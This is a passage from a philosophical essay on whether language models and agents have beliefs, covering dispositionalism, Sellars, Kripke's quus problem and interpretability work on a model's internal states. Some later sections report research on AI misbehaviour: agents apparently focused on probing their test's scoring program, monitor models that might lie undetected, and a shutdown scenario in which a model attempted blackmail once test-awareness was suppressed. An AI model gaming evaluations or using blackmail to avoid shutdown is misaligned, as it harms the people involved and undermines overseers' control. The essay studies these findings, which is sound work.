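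This version of dispositionalism makes it very easy to qualify as a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on this view, a much simpler program that learns from rewards and produces no language could also have beliefs. A robot controlled by Block's lookup table would also qualify, unless the dispositionalist required dispositions to move from one mental state to another. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a language agent that lacked those could still be a borderline believer if it had the other dispositions.

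We take the *intentional stance* towards something when we treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Daniel Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". We could treat a thermometer this way, but we would learn nothing that we couldn't learn from knowing how it is built, so Dennett required the stance to explain more than that. It does explain more about the party agent, because without the agent's goal we have only a long list of conversations with little in common. A programmer could also predict what the agent will do by reading its file, but she would have to read the sentences there as goals and plans, so she would be using much the same strategy.

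Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, accepts loose talk of what a chatbot believes because it helps us make sense of what the chatbot writes. But in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that we can't ask a simple chatbot to go and see whether a pot is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" best fits creatures that can find something out and change what they do as a result, so we need less caution in using it for a system with a camera, tools or a body, even a simulated one. His claim is about when the word is appropriate, and he leaves open what belief is.

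*Psychofunctionalism* is less favourable to the agent. It defines mental states by their roles, as Lewis did, but takes those roles from a scientific theory of human psychology instead of what everyone knows about the mind. The designers of Smallville made memories and plans work together much as people commonly think they do, so the agent does well by Lewis's definition. But people's memories fade, and people partly reconstruct them during recall, while the agent's text file keeps every sentence word for word. If such details belong to the role of belief, the agent has no beliefs. Critics call this chauvinistic, because it would also deny beliefs to an alien with a perfect memory. A psychofunctionalist can answer that only some findings about people describe what belief is, but then needs a way to tell which ones.

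Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also apply Fodor's theory of inner sentences. They conclude that the agent has a language of thought, and that this language is English, because the sentences in its memory stream are true or false, affect what the agent does, and combine roughly as we expect beliefs and desires to combine. One difficulty is that English sentences get their meaning from English speakers, while Fodor's inner sentences were supposed to help explain what words mean and so couldn't get their meaning from words. The memory stream also leaves out much of what the agent relies on. For example, it need not include the fact that guests like to be told the time of a party, because the model already has that information.

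### Starting with what anyone can see

All these theories try to say what makes it true that something has a belief. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can settle the matter without choosing between them. They defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that believes and wants things, makes plans and acts on them. Their argument has two premises:

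1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
2. Mental abilities come in connected groups. Anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.

Cappelen and Dever deny that this is functionalism. A functionalist holds that a system has beliefs *because* its states play the right role, while they claim only that what ChatGPT does is strong evidence that it has beliefs. They are therefore untroubled by Searle's room and Block's machine, which show at most that a system could behave this way without thinking. That possibility doesn't defeat the evidence, just as the possibility that a man standing over a body with a knife is innocent doesn't make it unreasonable to suspect him. They think a sceptic has to identify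 something that people have and ChatGPT lacks, and show that thinking requires it.

That is a fair demand, but the first premise needs support because it already attributes understanding to ChatGPT. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and would put our success rate well above 99 per cent. They admit that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, fooled some people, but say the illusion never lasted long. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, answer that chatbots can become less accurate in long conversations. They add that even a chatbot that stayed consistent might only be producing a stronger version of the same illusion.

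Our success in attributing minds to people and not to refrigerators is weak evidence that we would judge a talking machine correctly, because until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we don't rely on a human appearance, since we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But this shows only what we take to be signs of a mind, not whether those signs are reliable.

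Their evidence about planning also has a gap. They point out that ChatGPT will produce a plan for a weekend in Paris, but a travel agent can do that without planning to go there. A language agent that writes a plan and then acts on it is a much better example of something that *has* a plan.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss evidence that language models plan badly. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues used puzzles about stacking blocks. In one, a blue block sits on a yellow one and the task is to reverse them, which takes two moves: putting the blue block on the table, then the yellow block on top of it. An early model produced a workable plan for about 1 per cent of such puzzles, while people managed 78 per cent. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the study, concluded that models only recall and adapt plans from their training texts. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are often irrational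 too, and that doing something badly doesn't show that you can't do it.

The figure for the models is now out of date. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all of the standard puzzles, and about half when the researchers disguised them with unrelated words. The lower score suggests that familiar wording helped, but recall alone doesn't easily explain the successes.

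### Training a child and training a model

None of this explains what it would be for the agent to get something wrong. If it has stored the sentence "The party is on 14 February" and tells a neighbour the 15th, we want to call that a mistake. For Sellars, a sentence has a meaning only if there are correct and incorrect ways to use it.

Sellars explained this through the training of children. Under one of his *ought-to-be* rules, a child should call red things "red", but the rule isn't an instruction to her. Her parents can reason that if children ought to respond this way, then parents ought to do whatever is likely to bring it about. This gives the parents an *ought-to-do* rule, which is an instruction to act. The child comes to conform to the ought-to-be rule because her parents obey the ought-to-do rule.

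Sellars called the result *pattern-governed behaviour*. The child's remarks fit a pattern because training has strengthened some of her tendencies and weakened others, not because she intends them to fit it. Natural selection produced the patterns in bees' dances in a similar way, without a trainer.

Developers who train a model on people's judgements do something comparable:

| | The child | The model |
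|---|---|---|
| At the start | She makes noises that sound like words | It continues texts in ways that earlier training made likely |
| Who has a standard in mind | Her parents | Its developers and the people who rate its answers |
| What the trainers do | They encourage correct remarks and discourage others | They rate some answers above others, and an algorithm adjusts the model |
| What changes | Her habits | Its weights |
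| What the learner must know about the rule | Nothing at first | Nothing |
| What comes later | She talks about words, and corrects other people and herself | It can write criticisms of answers, including its own |

The comparison is closest in the middle rows. The parents can see the tomato their child is talking about, but someone rating an answer may have only the text. Developers of agents can go further by rewarding success at a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Training then shapes what the agent does as well as what it says.

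Sellars would accept that a model could make inferences without ever consulting a rule. Ordinary inference is a trained response, and a person can make inferences before she can state a rule for them. Suppose one man thinks "All men are mortal" and goes straight on to "No non-mortals are men". Another reasons that he is entitled to say the first sentence, that this entitles him to say the second, and so he says it. According to Sellars, only the first man infers one sentence from the other, because the second is deciding what he may say.

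The bottom row is harder to assess. In Sellars's account, the child eventually understands the standards others judged her by, applies them to her own remarks, and can even propose better ones. A model can produce a good criticism of its own answer, but that doesn't settle whether it treats the standard as applying to itself.

### 68 + 57

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke published a problem that shows why we can't tell what counts as a mistake from a description of someone's habits alone. Suppose you have never added any number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You add 8 and 7 to get 15, write down 5, carry 1, and reach 125.

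A sceptic tells you that the answer should have been 5. He suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*, which we can write as ⊕:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

All the sums you have done fit this function as well as they fit addition. The sceptic says you should answer 5 to go on as before. This is absurd, but it is hard to say what fact about you makes it false. If you say you learned to add by counting two heaps of stones together, the sceptic will reply that by "count" you meant something that gives the usual result only for heaps of fewer than 57 stones.

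A natural answer is that you were always *disposed* to say 125, even though nobody had asked. Kripke raised three difficulties for this. Your dispositions are finite, since you would die before you finished reading some numbers, but addition covers those numbers too. You are also disposed to make mistakes. If Tom tends to forget to carry, he will say that 68 + 57 is 115. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever function his dispositions follow, he has correctly worked out some other function, and he could never make a mistake. Appealing to what he would say if he made no errors doesn't help, because we can't identify his errors until we know which function he means.

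Kripke's third and most general difficulty is that a disposition settles what you *will* say, while meaning addition is supposed to settle what you *should* say. This is a problem for Stalnaker's definitions, and for any functionalist who describes roles only by typical causes and effects.

Sellars can say that Tom's answer is a mistake because his teachers were training him to add. But his teachers, too, have done only a finite number of sums, so the sceptic can ask why they weren't teaching him quus. Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We say that Tom means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough and he accepts our corrections. This describes well how we treat learners, but it is less clear how it allows for a mistake that everyone makes. Lewis thought some functions are more natural than others, so that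 addition is a better interpretation than quus unless something counts against it.

The same problem arises when engineers train machines, and there the rival interpretation is often just as natural. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program usually ran past it to the right-hand end. Its training fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the end". Running past the coin was a mistake by the trainers' standard, but nothing in the program's dispositions makes it a mistake.

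We therefore have to be careful when we say what an agent is trying to do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated a group of OpenAI agents for the research nonprofit METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), they concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the scoring program for their test worked. They based this on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, most of which they had to have other AI programs analyse.

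Wijk called that analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, because the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if the model they relied on had lied to them. The conclusion about motive may well be the best explanation of what the agents did and wrote, which is what the intentional stance requires. But the agents' written reasoning is one more thing they produced, and it might not reveal what caused their actions. (Evidence from inside a model belongs to the next case.)

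### Responding to a rule and owning it

If you tell a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, it will probably thank you and correct itself, but it may say Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton uses this example in *Do LLMs Speak?* to distinguish responding to norms from owning them. A system responds to norms if it adjusts what it says when it makes a mistake. A speaker owns them if she also regards her claims as commitments of her own, can defend them with reasons, and accepts that others may hold her to them.

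Leighton argues that language models respond to norms without owning them, and that memory and written reasoning don't change this. A model might reason that an action is right and later, after a slight change of wording, conclude that the same action is wrong. Even if a program gives it the earlier reasoning, the model may treat that reasoning only as more text to continue. To own its conclusion, it would have to recognise the earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding, and either defend it or take it back.

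There is a good case for requiring ownership before we say that an agent has a plan. If Ann tells her friends she will give a party and then doesn't, she owes them an explanation, and saying that her forecast was wrong isn't enough. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention settles a question about what to do, so we can arrange other things around it without constantly deciding again. For Brandom, even a plain assertion commits the speaker to giving reasons for it. A system with no such commitments might produce the words of a plan or an assertion without planning or asserting anything.

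But small children say and want things long before anyone can hold them to what they say. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" makes herself understood, and Leighton accepts that speakers can take part in language without owning its norms. Sellars similarly allows that beginners' words can have meaning because they use them in regular ways, even while only their trainers know the rules. On this view, somebody has to own the norms, but not every speaker has to. Adults also hold inconsistent opinions for years without noticing, and we don't conclude that they have no opinions. Leighton can fairly reply that adults usually feel some pressure to explain themselves when we point out the inconsistency.

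It is less clear that a machine could never own a commitment. Leighton says that the gap is conceptual and that better training won't close it, but also that the argument concerns only current systems. Even if the distinction is conceptual, whether a particular system can own a commitment depends on how it works. Engineers could build a language agent that keeps a list of what it has told people, checks new plans against the list, and explains or withdraws a statement when it finds a conflict. If it did this reliably for years, Leighton would have to say what was still missing. The answer might be self-awareness. If that means consciousness, it raises the dispute over Kriegel's view again, but if it means keeping track of what one has said and done, a memory stream already provides some of it.

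Ownership therefore seems necessary for some attributions and not for others. Suppose a language agent tells Ann that it will book her train by noon, puts this in its plan, and then fails to do it. She can say it planned to book the train and didn't, because the plan explains why it looked up the times and asked for her card number. If she says it broke a promise, she implies that it owes her something, and for now she would have to take that complaint to the company that runs it.

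## An internal state of a language model labelled as a thought

If you give Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In July 2026, researchers at the company reported finding a state inside the model that they could label "spider". When they replaced it with the corresponding state for "ant", the model wrote "6". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes such measurements as "a window into a model's thought processes".

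This evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, so it avoids one weakness of a software agent's written reasoning. But it doesn't settle what someone claims about a state by labelling it "spider", or whether a correctly labelled state is a thought.

### A probe that reads "Paris"

Researchers often label an internal state by training a probe on it and then changing the state to see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. They can go wrong if they stop at the probe, as an invented example shows.

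Suppose a tiny model reads a text about either Paris or Rome and names the country the city is in. Its internal state consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. Both are usually 1 for texts about Paris and 0 for texts about Rome. The last step of the model computes two scores and writes the country with the higher one:

score for "France" = *x*

score for "Italy" = 1 − *x*

Neither formula uses *y*, which is left over from some earlier step. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a probe on *y*. It reads "Paris" whenever *y* is above 0.5, and it is right about 980 of 1,000 texts. She then takes a text about Paris and changes the numbers by hand:

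| State (*x*, *y*) | The probe reads | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unchanged | Paris | France |
| (1, 0), with *y* changed | Rome | France |
| (0, 1), with *x* changed | Paris | Italy |

Changing *y* reverses the probe's reading but doesn't affect the answer. Similarly, a speedometer's needle reliably indicates a car's speed, but pushing the needle back doesn't slow the car.

If the researcher calls *y* the model's thought of Paris because of the 980 correct readings, she is claiming that *y* stands in a certain relation to Paris, or at least to texts about Paris. That claim is true, but *y* has no function in the model, so it can't be a •Paris• in Sellars's sense. The number *x* is a better candidate because the model uses it. However, "Lyon" and "French" also lead to "France", so before calling *x* a •Paris•, we would want it to play a part in other inferences, such as those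 about the Seine or the Louvre.

### From a vector to a word

An ordinary probe looks for a subject that the researcher has chosen in advance. Gurnee and colleagues instead wanted to find out which words a state disposes the model to write, whatever they are. Their method is the *Jacobian lens*, named after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. It works on the vectors that a model builds up from layer to layer:

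1. The researchers take a vector at one layer and calculate how slight changes to it would affect the model's final vectors, at the same place in the text and at later places.
2. They repeat this across 1,000 texts and average the results, which removes effects peculiar to one text.
3. They combine the average with the model's own table for turning final vectors into tokens. This gives every token a direction at that layer. Pushing a vector in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.
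4. To label a new vector, they work out how strongly it points in each token's direction and list the tokens with the highest scores.

If *h* is the new vector and *v*(*w*) is the direction for the token *w*, the score is, apart from a final rescaling:

score of *w* = *v*(*w*) · *h*

The dot tells us to multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.

Taken literally, the label "spider" means that states like this one tend to lead the model to write "spider" sooner or later. This is a causal claim, unlike the claim that a probe can read "Paris" from *y*. It resembles a deliberately simple picture of silent thought that Sellars used in *Meaning as functional classification*, in which someone who silently thinks that it is raining has a short-term tendency to say so out loud. Sellars considered this only a first approximation because it leaves out the inner episodes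 that explain the tendency. To find anything like those episodes in a model, researchers have to show that the state also affects what the model writes when it doesn't write "spider".

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Suppose a vector has three entries, rather than the thousands in a real model. The first measures how far the vector points towards "spider", and the second how far it points towards "ant". The state (5, 1, 3) then gets the label "spider". The researchers swap the first two entries, which gives (1, 5, 3), and let the rest of the model run as usual. In a real model the directions overlap, so the swap takes more algebra, but it still leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

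After this swap the model wrote "6". The animal swap and others like it took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the sequence of layers than the number swaps, so the model seems to have arrived at the spider first and the number of legs afterwards. If the direction for "spider" already contained a little of the direction for "8", and the swap simply inserted a new answer, both kinds of swap should have started to work at the same depth.

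Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also built probes for the middle steps without using the lens, and split each probe into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in a typical probe, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers stopped that swap from restoring the part that the lens reads. So most of what the probes measured had little effect of its own on these answers, rather like *y*.

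Another experiment is more relevant to Sellars's account. The researchers gave the model several unfinished sentences about France's capital, language and continent. Each time, they swapped "France" for "China" in the model's internal state, and the model completed the sentence with a fact about China. A single state therefore took part in several different internal transitions. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original label had been weak.

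These results make it reasonable to call the state in the first example a partial •spider•, but they don't show that it has anything to do with real spiders. The interventions connect the state with tokens such as "8" and "6", and a model trained on the imaginary language English*, in which the same words have different meanings, would respond to them in the same way. Anyone who says the state is about spiders still has to appeal to causal links to the world or to the history of training, as they would for a text-only model's words.

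### A shared workspace

The study's title refers to a theory of the human mind that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes and one *global workspace*, a small shared store whose contents all of them can use. Information in the workspace is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the brain processes the rest without the person noticing.

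Gurnee and colleagues argue that the states their lens can label play a similar part in a language model. At each point in a text, they removed the ten strongest labelled directions, except those for words the model was about to write. The model's accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell sharply, and it fell nearly to zero when the removal covered the most layers. The model could still answer ordinary multiple-choice questions and tell whether a review was favourable. It did better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it had less to keep track of internally.

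The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped turn Baars's idea into a theory of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the study a landmark and describe some of the labelled states as "covert thoughts". They also point out that loops of activity sustain a thought in the brain, whereas information passes through a model's layers in one direction, and the model can extend its reasoning only by writing more tokens and reading them back.

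In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited reviews published by Anthropic, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's states are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that those states belong to a single workspace. One mechanism might make certain states useful for arithmetic and another might make other states useful for creative writing, with little interaction between the two. This matters for the functional reading because the thoughts that Jones attributed to his neighbours could lead to one another whatever they were about, so states that never interacted would be less like the thoughts of one thinker.

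The study takes no position on whether the model has experiences, so if original aboutness comes from consciousness, the study leaves open whether the model's internal state has it.

### Labels without work, and work without labels

In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the label "Spanish" appeared whatever the researchers asked it to do. They then swapped the internal state labelled "Spanish" for the one labelled "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model now wrote "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. In these last two tasks, the state labelled "Spanish" was present but had next to no effect. The results were much the same for eight passages.

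The state may still be a •Spanish•, because what counts is what it would do across a range of tasks. It is idle only in some tasks, while *y* in the invented example is idle in every task. Ann's belief that her bank closes at five does nothing while she peels potatoes, and it is still a belief. But we would expect a belief about the language of a passage to affect how someone continues the passage, so two or more states in the model seem to share the role that we would attribute to one belief in a person. People may divide this role in a similar way, since a fluent speaker can put an adjective in the right place without ever having thought of it as an adjective.

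The lens can also miss information that the model is using, so an empty reading doesn't show that the information is absent or unused. When the model continued a text with short lines, it broke the lines at about the right length, so something in it must have kept track of the number of characters. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the lines ended. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

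The same label can also go with different roles in different layers, so reporting only that "spider" was active leaves out what the state was doing. In one task, directions in earlier layers helped keep the model from mentioning a concept, while naming the concept depended on directions in later layers. In the last few layers, the labels mostly give the word the model is about to write.

### Choosing the words

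The available vocabulary limits how accurate a label can be. With an ordinary probe, the researcher supplies the word. The lens takes its words from the model's list of tokens, which leaves less room for wishful thinking, but a concept may not match a single token. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions into the text a model reads, shows up only as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Butlin and colleagues point out that the list may have separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", which all mean the same thing, and no entry for "sheepdog". They suspect that the labels only approximate the concepts the model uses.

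Sellars would not object to our describing the model's states in our own words, since dot quotes do the same, and how close the match must be depends on our purpose. But the lens ranks the words on its list even when none of them is a good sample, and the reader may then mistake the top word for a good match.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model not to think about a subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The subject appeared in the lens anyway. So did the word "damn", in 82 per cent of trials with the finished model and 30 per cent with an earlier version that Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant. "Damn" never appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the subject. They suggest, tentatively, that the finished model was registering its failure, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure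 produced the word. The instruction alone might have done so. People say "damn" for many reasons, and the lens doesn't show which one applies here.

### From a word to a belief

Ann believes a whole proposition, *that Venice is sinking*, but the lens produces only single words. A readout with "small", "planet", "hot" and "star" would fit a thought about a small planet and a hot star just as well as one about a hot planet and a small star, which is the many-property problem again. Gurnee and colleagues say that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combines them, and they think there may well be structure that their method can't detect.

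Even if the state expressed a complete proposition, we would not know whether the model believed it. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. The state carried content, but we have no reason to say that the model believed anything about oranges. In another case, the lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line of a couplet. The model ended the line with "the coming fight", and when the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "the morning light". That state worked more like part of a plan than a belief.

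Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions for calling something in a model a representation of its beliefs. They have in mind a state from which we could read how far the model treats each sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, name four conditions, which we can set beside the workspace study:

| Condition | What it asks for, roughly | Evidence from the workspace study |
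|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks true sentences as true on subjects the model knows about | Little, since a single word is neither true nor false |
| Coherence | The state doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true | No direct test |
| Uniformity | The state marks truth in the same way whatever the subject | The lens works on many subjects but doesn't look for a mark of truth |
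| Use | The state affects what the model goes on to write or do | A good deal, from the swaps |

None of these conditions is enough alone. The number *y* is an accurate guide to the city but fails the condition of use. Accuracy can also mislead because a state that tracks what most people believe would usually be accurate on easy subjects. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to tell true sentences from false ones and found that many did badly once the sentences contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to be roughly coherent, so coherence can't single out the model's beliefs either. A record of Le Verrier's beliefs about the planets would be coherent, and a model could use it to write a story about him without believing in Vulcan.

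Uniformity is the most debatable of the four. If a model marked truth in the same way for geography and medicine, we could test a probe on geography, where we know the answers, and then use it on medical questions where we don't. That would make the model's beliefs much easier to discover, but it is a weaker reason to think a state must be uniform to be a belief, since Ann's brain might store her beliefs about cities differently from her beliefs about illnesses. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity departs from some popular definitions of belief, and that on many accounts a believer needs no internal representations at all.

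### Keeping a log of thoughts

David Chalmers, who answered Putnam's argument about the rock, has set a more ambitious goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to build a *thought logging* system, which would list an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions as they change. For the question about legs, part of an ideal log might read:

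- Believes that the animal that spins webs is a spider
- Believes that spiders have eight legs
- Intends to write the number of legs

The lens supplies a few nouns for such a list, but someone still has to add "believes" or "intends" and write the rest of each sentence. Chalmers would also like the log to give the system's reasons, where possible, and the mechanism behind each attitude. For people, we have only partial methods, based mostly on behaviour and occasionally on known links with brain states. He thinks we have a head start with AI systems because researchers can record and change their internal numbers.

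Chalmers's logging system takes in facts about the AI system's algorithm, "perhaps along with relevant environmental facts". Whether it includes the environmental facts matters because, if Putnam was right about Twin Earth, two systems could run the same algorithm and have thoughts about different liquids. A log based on the algorithm alone would then sometimes leave out what a thought is about, though it would do better at recording Lewis's narrow content.

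Propositions in a log could label internal states as numbers on a thermometer label temperatures, which is how Lewis used them, even though the phrase "attitudes to propositions" sounds relational. Sellars could read the same log entry as a classification, in which "that spiders have eight legs" is a sample of what the state does. All three readings require the log to get the inferences right, so engineers could make progress on those inferences before philosophers agree on a reading.

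### Representing something and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide the question of whether a language model has beliefs, desires and intentions into two parts: whether it has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

They answer yes to the first question. Philosophers have explained representation by the information a state carries, by what causes it, by a match between the structure of states and the structure of things, and by the function a state has acquired through selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of all four kinds of theory. That is a good way to argue while the theories are in dispute, but they can still classify a particular state differently. The number *y* may count as a representation on the first kind of theory because it carries information about Paris,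 but it doesn't count as one on the last kind because it never had any effects for training to select.

They find the evidence about action inconclusive. Models showed some signs of the right dispositions, particularly in game-theory situations, where one player's best choice depends on what others do. But a state that represents rain isn't yet a belief if nothing the system does depends on its taking the rain to be real.

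In a later experiment in the workspace study, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and parts of words like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 of 180 after it. In most of the other runs after the removal, it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

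The model may have believed the situation was fake and behaved better as a result, since the states arose from evidence in the emails and affected what it did, as a belief should. But Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, has a simpler explanation for part of the result. Removing these directions may just make the model less likely to write words like "fake", and what it writes early in its reasoning affects what it decides later. Nanda expects some of the effect to be real, since the unaltered model avoided blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by blocking the words from the output, leaving the internal states alone, and checking whether the blackmail attempts still appear.

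Nanda and two junior researchers also tried the method on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reproduced several of the main results, though often more weakly. The experiments with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model is less capable or because the researchers made mistakes in the set-up. On factual questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer consistently worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the directions for "France" and "Paris" were closely related. If so, the swap may have changed a general state for French things, much as *x* might be a •French• rather than a •Paris•.

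He is nevertheless convinced that Claude has internal states that store the intermediate steps of its reasoning, and that the lens gives partial access to them. He expects the lens to miss some of these states and to produce many false positives. He would use it mainly at the start of an investigation, to suggest explanations for a model's behavior that other methods can then test.
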